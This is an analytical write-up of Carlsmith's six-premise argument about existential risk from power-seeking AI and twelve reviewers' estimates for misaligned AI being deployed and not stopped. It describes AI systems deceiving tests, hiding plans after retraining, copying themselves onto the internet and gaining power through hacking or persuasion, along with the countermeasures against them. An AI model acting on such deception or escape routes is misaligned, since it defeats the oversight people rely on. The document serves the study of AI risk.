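# Forecasts of Whether Misaligned AI Would Be Deployed and Not Stopped: How Far They Differ and What They Rest On

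## The two steps in Carlsmith's argument and the estimates he gave

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe depend on two predictions about what people will do. The first is that companies, governments or other actors will deploy dangerous AI systems, possibly after warnings. The second is that people will then fail to stop those systems before humanity permanently loses power. Neither event has happened, so researchers cannot estimate the probabilities from past cases and have instead asked people to judge them. A structured procedure of this kind, in which participants state probabilities and often write down their reasons, is usually called an elicitation.

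Several of these elicitations stem from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for such a risk into six premises and gave a probability for each. Invited reviewers then gave their own probabilities, some far from his. So did a group of superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment recruited for the task. Superforecasters are people selected for their accurate record on forecasting questions, mostly short-term and geopolitical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has asked superforecasters and AI specialists related questions.

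### Six premises and one multiplication

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does agentic planning but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

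Carlsmith examines misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI system's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. He contrasts this with ordinary faults. For example, a flaw in the objectives of a system that runs an electrical grid might lead it to send electricity to one town and cut off another during storms. That would do harm, but engineers could fix the flaw. A system that hacked into extra computers or resisted repair would be much harder to contain.

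He later gave the premises short names in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table lists these names next to his original estimates.

| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
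| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
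| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

High-Impact Failures comes closest to the deployment step, the claim that misaligned systems are deployed and do great damage. Disempowerment comes closest to the correction step, the claim that people fail to stop the damage in time.

Every number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing on the assumption that something else is true. If a flight has a 10% chance of landing late, and a late landing gives a passenger a 60% chance of missing the next flight, then the chance of both is 10% × 60%, or 6%. Carlsmith's calculation has the same form with more links:

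0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimates give about a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. They also imply a 13.5% chance that such AI causes trillion-dollar damage by that date and a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power.

Carlsmith's estimates for the two steps multiply to 26% (65% × 40%). This is the probability he gave that deployment does great damage and correction then fails, if APS systems are feasible, people have strong incentives to build them and safe versions are much harder to make. His total is about a fifth of that, mainly because he thought there was only a 21% chance that all three conditions would hold.

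Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment applies only to a world that has already suffered more than $1 trillion of damage from AI systems that seek power and that people find attractive to use. He warned that forecasters may struggle to imagine the earlier premises as true, which would distort their answers to the later ones. Critics add that multiplying many steps can make the total artificially low.

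In replies under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith argued that practically any catastrophe of this type has to pass through his last three premises, which include these two steps. He thought a catastrophe could bypass the earlier premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system might escape from a laboratory although nobody found it attractive to deploy. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

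### What the fourth premise combines

In Carlsmith's final statement of the argument, premise four is that at least a few of the APS systems in use will receive inputs that lead them to seek power in "misaligned and high-impact ways". An input is information a system receives through the channels its designers intended, such as a typed request. High-impact means that the systems involved together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

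So premise four is true only if someone deploys a misaligned system, the system meets circumstances in which it seeks power, and the damage passes the threshold. Carlsmith gave one probability for all three conditions together. A forecaster who thought deployment 95% likely, and damage on that scale 68% likely if deployed, would give 65%. So would a forecaster who put deployment at 70% and the damage at 93%, even though the two disagree about how reckless people are and how destructive the systems would be.

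Premise three, Alignment Difficulty, already covers part of the deployment question. It concerns systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy" and that Carlsmith calls practically PS-misaligned (PS stands for power-seeking), meaning that they would seek power on at least one of the inputs they would in fact receive. A deployed system of this type will therefore sooner or later receive an input that leads it to seek power. Premise four mostly adds that somebody deploys such a system and that the consequences are large. In explaining his 40% for Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith also mentions that regulation, liability and fear of personal harm would make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy, which a reader might expect to find only under premise four.

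No premise in Carlsmith's argument deals only with cases where people deploy a system despite a warning. The final wording of premise three allows that decision-makers may not know the system is misaligned. His chapter on deployment offers a way to separate these cases by distinguishing what decision-makers believe about a system from what they stand to gain or lose by using it.

In an unwitting deployment, the developers test a system, see it behave well and release it in the mistaken belief that it is aligned. They may have missed deception, or the system may have behaved well on every test and met a dangerous situation only after release. In a knowing deployment, the developers suspect or even expect trouble but go ahead because they want the profit, fear a rival or think they can contain whatever happens. Many cases fall between these two, with developers putting the chance of misalignment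 at, say, a few per cent and accepting the risk. Carlsmith also mentions "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment before anyone decides to release it.

All of these count towards the 65%, and he did not say how much each contributes. Without that breakdown, it is hard to tell whether warnings would help. Better tests might prevent much unwitting deployment, but they would do little to stop a government that has read the results and fears falling behind.

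### Reasons for the deployment estimate

Carlsmith begins his chapter on deployment with reasons to doubt that misaligned AI would be deployed. People don't always use a technology that is hard to make safe. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would stop flying, and house-cleaning robots that killed pets would find few buyers. Failures also cost companies money. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner (he dates them to 2017, but they happened in 2018 and 2019), which cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He therefore sets aside systems that misbehave openly and focuses on those useful enough to tempt someone to deploy them.

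The first reasons Carlsmith gives for expecting deployment anyway are competition and externalities. An externality here is a harm that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit while the rest of the world shares the danger, much as most of the harm from a factory's carbon emissions falls on people other than its owner. Competition adds to the pressure because safety work takes time away from improving capability. A developer who fears losing a lead may cut testing, and competitors may respond by cutting theirs.

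His precedent for this is climate change, though he notes where it fits badly. Emitters suffer little personal harm, and only after a delay, whereas a large AI failure could harm the people who caused it, perhaps at once. He also offers the pharmaceutical industry as a counterexample. Drug companies gain from reaching the market first, yet their safety standards have not collapsed, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces keep the minimum high. These two opposing examples show that such races can happen, but not how often to expect them.

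The number of actors matters because it may take only one careless actor to deploy a dangerous system. Once some developers can build APS systems, more will follow, and they will differ in caution, in values and in the laws that bind them. Even if each is fairly careful, the combined risk can be large. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Carlsmith. He points out that safety can be correlated across developers, for example if alignment proves easy for everyone, and correlation would make the number of developers matter less.

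Carlsmith's argument about usefulness relies on a thought experiment. Scientists create chimpanzees cleverer than any human, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns, but in some circumstances they would seize power for themselves. Carlsmith thinks people would find it increasingly hard not to use them. In a pandemic, people would be under strong pressure to ask for a vaccine, and politicians or companies that refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those that did. The thought experiment illustrates the temptation and explains why good performance in tests could raise the danger, but it is not evidence of what people have actually done.

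Deception is the reason with some experimental support. A system whose objectives would be easier to reach after release has an incentive to behave well until then. In an earlier chapter Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test. When he varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, and some of them passed. Carlsmith also cites negotiation programs that learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later. These results show that selection can produce behaviour that passes a test for the wrong reason, but they come from very simple systems and do not measure how often an advanced one would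 fool developers. Carlsmith called deception "a fairly specific behavior" and expected people to be on the lookout for it.

Carlsmith explains his 65% estimate only briefly. He assigns 35% to the premise being false because he expects visible failures well before a trillion-dollar one, because the systems might have limited capabilities or short planning horizons, and because people have strong reasons to prevent mistakes on that scale. He weighs these against the variety of actors and his pessimism about international coordination, again using climate change as the example. He expects the less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the risk and others to feel pressure to follow. He doesn't calculate the 65% from these considerations, which would also be compatible with 40% or 85%.

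### Reasons for the correction estimate

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

How much time people would have depends on take-off, the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than that of 2021 to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. Writers often imagine take-off as sudden and tend to treat as one several ideas that Carlsmith separates. A take-off can be fast in calendar time, discontinuous (much faster than past trends would suggest), or concentrated (one actor ends up far ahead of the rest), and it may or may not involve AI systems that speed up AI research. His argument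 assumes none of these, though he thinks a faster take-off leaves less time to learn from failures and turns a lead of a few months into a larger advantage.

A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that could prompt people to act before a worse one. Carlsmith expects some, because weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at judging when they will be caught, so their misbehaviour should show up early. But he gives several reasons why people may not respond adequately. Recognising a problem does not solve it, and a hasty repair may hide it. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only lies that the developers can detect. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings because they are better at predicting detection, which could make people think earlier repairs had worked. And some actors may understand the danger and continue, out of ambition or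 because a rival has not stopped.

In that last possibility, people ignore a warning. Carlsmith discusses it in the chapter on correction, although it concerns the decision to deploy. He uses warning shots again to explain the 65%, saying that trillion-dollar damage requires an inadequate response to earlier failures. Ignoring warnings therefore affects both steps. A forecaster who is confident that people heed warnings should give low numbers to both, so the two estimates are not independent evidence about the risk.

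Carlsmith again uses climate change as a precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, emissions were still causing escalating harm. Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to a culprit, which would make a response more likely. The example shows that a long and well-documented warning can fail to prevent harm, but it is a single case, and one in which the damage builds slowly.

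Carlsmith's examples on the other side concern what he calls corrective feedback loops. A serious incident can lead to recalls, new laws, changed markets or an international agreement, and a frightening enough one could bring bans that nobody would have thought possible before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950. Societies have refrained from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly on ethical grounds. He says that several of these histories are his own impressions, and he did not examine them in detail. They are relevant because in each of them people gave up or limited something they had the means and some incentive to pursue.

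The feedback could fail in several ways. Capabilities might advance faster than institutions can react. Safe methods might be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that those who use them fall behind, including people who rely on well-behaved AI systems to defend against misbehaving ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after release and act only when conditions favour them, for example after other failures had disrupted society.

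Even an uncorrected system would not necessarily gain control. Carlsmith lists routes to power, including hacking, money, computing resources, automated factories, persuasion and weapons, and he describes limits to most of them. A system that outperforms every individual expert may still be weaker than a large organisation with good technology. A system skilled at hacking would face the defences of its time, which AI may have strengthened. Semiconductor factories cost billions of dollars, and activity on that scale is hard to hide. But humans could lose power even if many systems with different objectives competed and none took over the world, much as chimpanzees live at the mercy of humans although no one person rules the earth. Humans might also end up sharing power with systems they could not dislodge, which Carlsmith considers dire and possibly unstable.

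Carlsmith justifies the 40% in only a few sentences. He reasons that $1 trillion of damage is very far from the loss of all human power, particularly if take-off is slow. But a world that has suffered that much damage has already failed to prevent serious harm, and he sees no assurance that it would recover. He cites no precedent here, and the nuclear and climate cases from his chapter could support a figure well above or well below 40%.

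### How firmly he held the numbers

Carlsmith called the overall result a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" and asked readers to hold the figures very lightly. He did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He used numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" hide disagreement, and a probability for each premise lets critics say which premises they dispute.

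When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%; in the 2021 forum replies he had put the low end at 0.1%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The scenario struck him as very specific, and he suspected that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong. He also had doubts because the people he discussed it with most were friends and colleagues who, like him, were heavily selected for worrying about it.

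In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, which allows a rough check on the two steps. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to deployed systems then disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The 20% covers deployment, correction and the final judgement that the result is a catastrophe. The corresponding estimates in the longer version multiply to nearly 25% (65% × 40% × 95%). The conditions differ slightly, because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives. The similar results only weakly support the estimates, because Carlsmith had tried to make his figures consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

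In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the overall probability to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains what had bothered him about the earlier estimate. A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance of APS systems together imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive. When he imagined facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that. He was therefore dissatisfied with the premises after Timelines, which include the two steps. If the whole increase had come from those two steps, their joint probability would have had to rise from 26% to just over 50%.

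Carlsmith acknowledged that little new evidence lay behind the change. A consistent forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later, so someone at 5% should see less than an even chance of ever more than doubling that figure. Carlsmith had more than doubled his soon after publication. He allowed that worrying evidence might have arrived since then, but thought it at least as likely that the first number had been wrong. He attributed the mistake partly to a gut feeling that advanced AI was unreal while it was far away, and he chose to trust the greater fear he expected to feel when it was close. He recognised that this was a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying, he pointed out, should not revise the odds of a crash because they feel afraid once on board.

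## The twelve invited reviewers of the report

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, invited people with a range of views to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. It published the answers of the twelve who gave permission, along with some replies from Carlsmith. Their estimates range from 10% to 95% for the deployment step and from far below 1% to 95% for the correction step.

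### How Open Philanthropy chose and questioned them

Carlsmith published the reviewers' answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) and explained in the comments how the reviewers were recruited. Open Philanthropy approached a few because it expected them to hold well-developed views that were more pessimistic or more optimistic than his. It approached others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also sent a note to the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, and a few reviewers came by other routes. One reader was surprised that the reviewers included no mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith answered that he would like more reviews from such people, but that their reaction had not been the priority. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this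 format.

Open Philanthropy picked some reviewers because they disagreed with Carlsmith, so the spread of the answers partly reflects whom it invited. The average answer would not estimate the opinion of AI researchers or any other profession. Some reviewers may also have known about more recent AI progress than others, since Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

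Reviewers read the draft and then filled in a form of twenty questions. For each part of the argument, the form has a short summary, a question about whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and a request for a rough probability. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine and that Carlsmith would take questions by email or phone while they read. Leopold Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), has some of the longest answers.

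Open Philanthropy described the claims as "imprecisely operationalized", meaning that they were not defined precisely enough to settle later whether they had come true. It wanted only a loose sense of what each reviewer believed, and it preferred rough numbers to words such as "plausible". A footnote suggested finding the number by comparing bets. For example, if someone would rather have a chance to win $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a one than if Kanye West becomes the next president, they think West has less than a 10% chance. Comparing bets helps people express a belief as a number, but it does not make the belief more accurate.

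The layout of the form makes the deployment estimates harder to interpret. Reviewers commented on Carlsmith's deployment chapter and then gave a probability for Alignment Difficulty, the third premise. They gave their probabilities for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment together, after a summary of the chapter on correction. A reviewer who became convinced that companies would release dangerous systems could therefore have raised their probability for Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures or both. Neither the premises nor the form treated deployment after a warning separately.

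Reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's estimates in the draft before they gave theirs. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Aschenbrenner simply accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, so his agreement adds little independent support.

### The estimates

The table shows the two steps alongside Alignment Difficulty, the last condition reviewers had to assume before estimating those steps. The overall figures are for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

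| Reviewer | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures (deployment) | Disempowerment (correction) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 95% | 95% for both steps and Catastrophe combined | (same figure) | above 77% |
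| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1, software engineer in an AI research team | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2, academic computer scientist | none given | above 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, assigned probabilities to the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. His 95% is the probability that deployed, misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe if such systems are feasible and alignment is hard. He also went through the six-premise version quickly and gave 95% to High-Impact Failures and 95% to Disempowerment. The product of those two figures is 90%, and the product of all six is about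 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version.

Soares saw this drop as a symptom of what he called the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will put each one near 50%, so six steps give about 1 in 64, whatever the subject. He thought later steps deserved more extreme probabilities, because if the first few have come true, some common cause is probably at work and will push the rest in the same direction. Even odds on each of the two steps alone would give 25%, close to Carlsmith's 26%, though this doesn't show that Carlsmith arrived at his figures that way.

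Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Where a common cause links the steps, he thought anyone making the argument should name it and estimate its probability separately. His candidates included a fast take-off and general incompetence in society's response. Such incompetence would make both reckless deployment and failed correction more likely.

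Two other reviewers doubted the overall probabilities they got by multiplying their own estimates. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel said he was surprised that his estimates implied 0.4%, because he would have expected a figure closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44%, but he said his real view was more pessimistic and gave 65% overall. Both reviewers' estimates for the individual steps may therefore be too low to reflect their overall views.

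### Why people might deploy misaligned systems

Carlsmith's discussion of why people might knowingly use misaligned systems changed Garfinkel's mind more than any other part of the report. Garfinkel also credited the thought experiment about chimpanzees cleverer than humans in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He largely agreed with the chapter and gave 50% for High-Impact Failures without explaining the number. Considerations and an analogy persuaded him, and he offered no case in which people had knowingly used misaligned systems.

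Soares expected much cruder mistakes than Carlsmith did. He imagined developers who find their system planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear, although colleagues warn that the training only hides the behaviour. In another example, a government has obtained a copy of a system and is already using it dangerously, so the original developers decide that releasing their own version is safer. He doubted that a system would need to look very safe before someone deployed it, because he thought people under enough pressure would persuade themselves that things were fine.

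To explain this expectation, Soares said he thought the future would be less like *Saving Private Ryan*, in which soldiers carry out a clear mission honourably, than like *Catch-22*, in which everyone blunders. He cited the 2016 elections and the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence, but did not say which decisions in them resembled deploying a dangerous AI system. Carlsmith agreed that both examples were instructive.

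Carlsmith found the example of the government with a stolen copy easy to imagine. But he thought that the head of a leading AI company who saw a literal plan to kill everyone would do much more than order another round of training. He was less sure of this for subtler warning signs. He also expected long delays between building a system and using it widely, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He doubted that an army would put its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced system it acquired. He added that incompetence can also make people too cautious. The public is often suspicious of new technology, and small accidents have provoked strong reactions against self-driving cars.

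Nanda thought the draft treated deployment too much as a calculation of costs and benefits and paid too little attention to bias, according to the summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. This matters for prevention because liability laws could change the calculation of a company that weighs its risks accurately, but would do less for one that underestimates the danger because it badly wants to release its product. Nanda's objection is a judgement about what Carlsmith left out, and the summary cites no study of bias to support it. Nanda's 63% is almost the same as Carlsmith's 65%, so the objection did not lead him to a noticeably higher estimate.

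Lifland, a forecaster, gave 90%, mainly because many actors might be able to build these systems. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to ask whether one dangerous system, or one group of systems, would disempower humanity. He thought the important question was whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Avoiding a catastrophe for a few years is not enough to reach that state, because new developers keep gaining the ability to cause one.

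Lifland explained the difference by analogy with strategy board games. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning, even if the game is far from over. He suggested that a win condition for AI might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safe and less agentic AI that watches for dangerous systems, and a large amount of alignment research. If such positions are hard to reach, failure could be very likely even though each step towards catastrophe looks doubtful. He suspected that people give the premises probabilities that are too low because very high ones seem overconfident.

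Carlsmith objected that a forecast of humanity reaching a good future would have to cover much more than misaligned AI, including the misuse of safe systems and disasters unrelated to AI. He accepted that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which no actor deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland conceded that risks from other sources were outside the project, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough. Lifland based his case on an analogy and on reasoning about numbers of actors. He also thought people might deploy systems that do not even look attractive, a possibility Carlsmith's premises leave out. Partly for that reason, he put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six premises.

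The summary gives less explanation for two other estimates. Tarsney's 40% reflects a somewhat more optimistic judgement about avoiding high-impact failures. Wallace gave 95%, but he objected to earlier premises. He thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 and suspected that anyone able to build them would also understand their goals. His low overall figure therefore depends little on confidence that people would refuse to deploy a dangerous system or could stop one.

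### Whether warnings would come and change behaviour

Soares doubted that a trillion-dollar warning shot would happen, because it requires a system powerful enough to do enormous damage but too weak to kill everyone, and he thought developers might pass through that range very quickly. In an analogy he admitted was poor, he supposed that a million hours of work by six-year-olds is useless for some task but a million hours by fourteen-year-olds is not. A technology that improves in large jumps could then go from useless to dangerous over a weekend.

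Carlsmith had some sympathy with this. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for Disempowerment, because worlds with trillion-dollar damage and worlds where humans lose all power might overlap more than that figure allowed. He made a similar argument when Aschenbrenner suggested that a frightening failure could lead to a worldwide moratorium. Carlsmith answered that systems able to frighten the world that badly but unable to succeed might fall within only a narrow range of capability.

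Kokotajlo, another forecaster of AI progress, also thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots. According to the summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he saw many ways that suitable warnings might fail to appear, and he expected an inadequate response to any that did appear. He considered disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had occurred, which fits his 95% estimate. The summary gives no precedent for these judgements about how events would unfold.

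Soares offered Covid-19 as a precedent for ignored warnings, calling it a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them. He thought this research had doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it. He argued that if governments cannot restrict it, they are unlikely to restrict AI, which has far larger commercial interests behind it and gives people benefits they can see. AI developers could also explain away an accident by saying that the system had been too stupid and that a cleverer one would not repeat the mistake.

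Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but he returned to his nuclear precedent, noting that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did much less damage than the pandemic. He also imagined a disaster in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could imagine research bans after that, and threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. The scenario illustrates how he expected people to react, but it is not evidence that they would.

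Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. He thought modern societies were far too cautious about technology and would shut down AI systems that began to misbehave. The authorities had suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He believed such trials could have brought the vaccine forward by at least six months, and the first country to run them would have gained a large advantage over its rivals. Carlsmith agreed that such caution was helpful to keep in mind but mentioned gain-of-function research as a counterexample.

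Both men cited real events, but from different parts of the response to Covid. Vaccines need a regulator's permission before the public can use them, but scientists can often carry out risky research long before a regulator considers any product based on it. Which precedent fits AI better depends partly on whether AI systems would need approval before release, and on whether they become dangerous during development or only after release.

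Both anonymous reviewers hoped that early failures would prompt people to fix the problem, but their estimates followed opposite patterns. Anonymous 1 expected warning shots and this kind of feedback to prevent high-impact failures and put deployment at 10%, but disempowerment at 90%. These estimates may be consistent because, once there has been a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have already failed and further failure becomes likely. Anonymous 2 put high-impact failures above 80% and disempowerment far below 1%, which makes sense if feedback comes mainly after great damage.

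Anonymous 1 also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, arguing that restraint on AI should be easier to organise because far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases. The number of actors who can emit is a known fact, but the number of future AI developers is a forecast, and Lifland's concern about many actors weighs against the argument. Anonymous 1 also thought that developers might need better control over an AI system's decisions before they could make it more capable.

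Anonymous 2 suggested that the first warnings might come from people misusing AI rather than from AI pursuing its own goals. If a criminal caused serious harm with an AI system, the resulting laws and defences might also help against misaligned systems. As summarised in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, this mechanism is plausible but has no historical case to support it.

Nanda's proposal to treat warning shots as a separate variable would have made these disagreements easier to see. Carlsmith's form combines the questions of whether a serious warning occurs, whether people respond, and whether the response works. Soares and Kokotajlo were pessimistic about both the warning and the response. Aschenbrenner expected people to respond strongly and to have effective means of doing so.

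### Whether rivals and defences could contain a misaligned system

Aschenbrenner put Disempowerment at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. He thought a catastrophe would require either "foom", a take-off so sudden that one system leaves everyone else behind, or deception that many systems kept up together for years. Otherwise, he expected misaligned AI to appear in a world that already had many other advanced systems, where competition would keep it in check.

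He supported this mainly by analogy with powerful human organisations. He described China as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and, in his view, badly misaligned aims. Other countries nevertheless keep it in check. Amazon's aims also differ from society's, but laws and markets steer it towards broadly useful activity. These cases give some reason to expect checks on a single misaligned agent whose rivals are comparably strong.

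Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems might protect humans no better than competition among humans protects chimpanzees. He imagined a future in which several very capable systems each try to maximise the clicks on a different website. The systems are too evenly matched for any to win, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. So Aschenbrenner needs to show that humans and the tools they control would remain competitive, not just that there would be many AI systems.

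Carlsmith saw two ways humans might stay competitive. They could learn to build aligned APS systems that perform as well as misaligned ones, which would solve the problem but might be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as strong cybersecurity, control of computing hardware and existing armies. He expected these to be temporary at best if AI systems kept improving, and he suspected that most of the disagreement was about how long the advantages would last.

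Aschenbrenner thought one such advantage was that narrow AI systems, built for limited tasks like defending computer networks, could resist hacking. He also thought it would be fairly easy to direct one AI system to fight another, such as by countering its disinformation, and he found it implausible that so many different systems would share a failure. Carlsmith replied that they would share an obvious one if nobody knew how to align APS systems at all. A misaligned defender might also seek power itself, and people who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom.

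Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States could control a system that was causing havoc by using its navy to stop chip shipments and firing missiles at the system's data centres. Carlsmith agreed that dependence on large data centres would make the biggest projects easier to track. But a system takes much more computing power to train than to run, so a finished one might be dangerous without a large share of the world's hardware. It could also hide, buy access or persuade people to help, and governments might not be sure enough of the danger to attack.

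Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about what deception would involve. Aschenbrenner pictured systems that behave well through years of testing and use, gain control of every major military, and only then reveal other aims. He found this somewhat implausible, particularly if rival countries' systems had to cooperate. Carlsmith did not think the argument depended on such a scenario. A system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly earn money, or win over a company, and become one of many problems that people never quite fix. Other systems might gain power openly by being useful, like the chimpanzees in his thought experiment.

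Carlsmith thought that systems able to plan and to understand the wider world would outperform narrower ones at science, strategy, persuasion and other tasks that bring power. He considered this assumption plausible but not guaranteed, and said it would be a great comfort if it were false. Researchers could test it by comparing the two kinds of system, which could settle part of this dispute. Examples from China or Amazon give little information about it. Carlsmith also took some comfort from a slow take-off with many competing systems, in which he expected humans and AI systems to bargain and trade before any system became overwhelmingly powerful.

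Levinstein, who gave 50%, wanted more discussion of the balance between aligned and misaligned AI systems and of the advantages humans have besides intelligence. He also thought people might hand power to AI voluntarily. The summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists these as gaps in the argument. Not all of them favour optimism, because human advantages help little if people voluntarily give them up.

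### What counts as losing power permanently

The reviewers may disagree about correction partly because they have different ideas of the outcome. Garfinkel gave Disempowerment 30% but found it hard to say which futures would qualify. He thought extinction clearly would, as would an AI government that took no account of humans. He was unsure about the world in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether those copies counted as human and on how far people had intended the change.

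Garfinkel also asked whether Carlsmith imagined a single disaster or a gradual loss in which different AI systems each took a little control from humans over many years. Carlsmith was more optimistic about very slow versions, because people might have time to notice and coordinate. He put most weight on two other possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain an advantage so large that nobody can oppose them. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in many separate ways, without a shared plan, within a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years.

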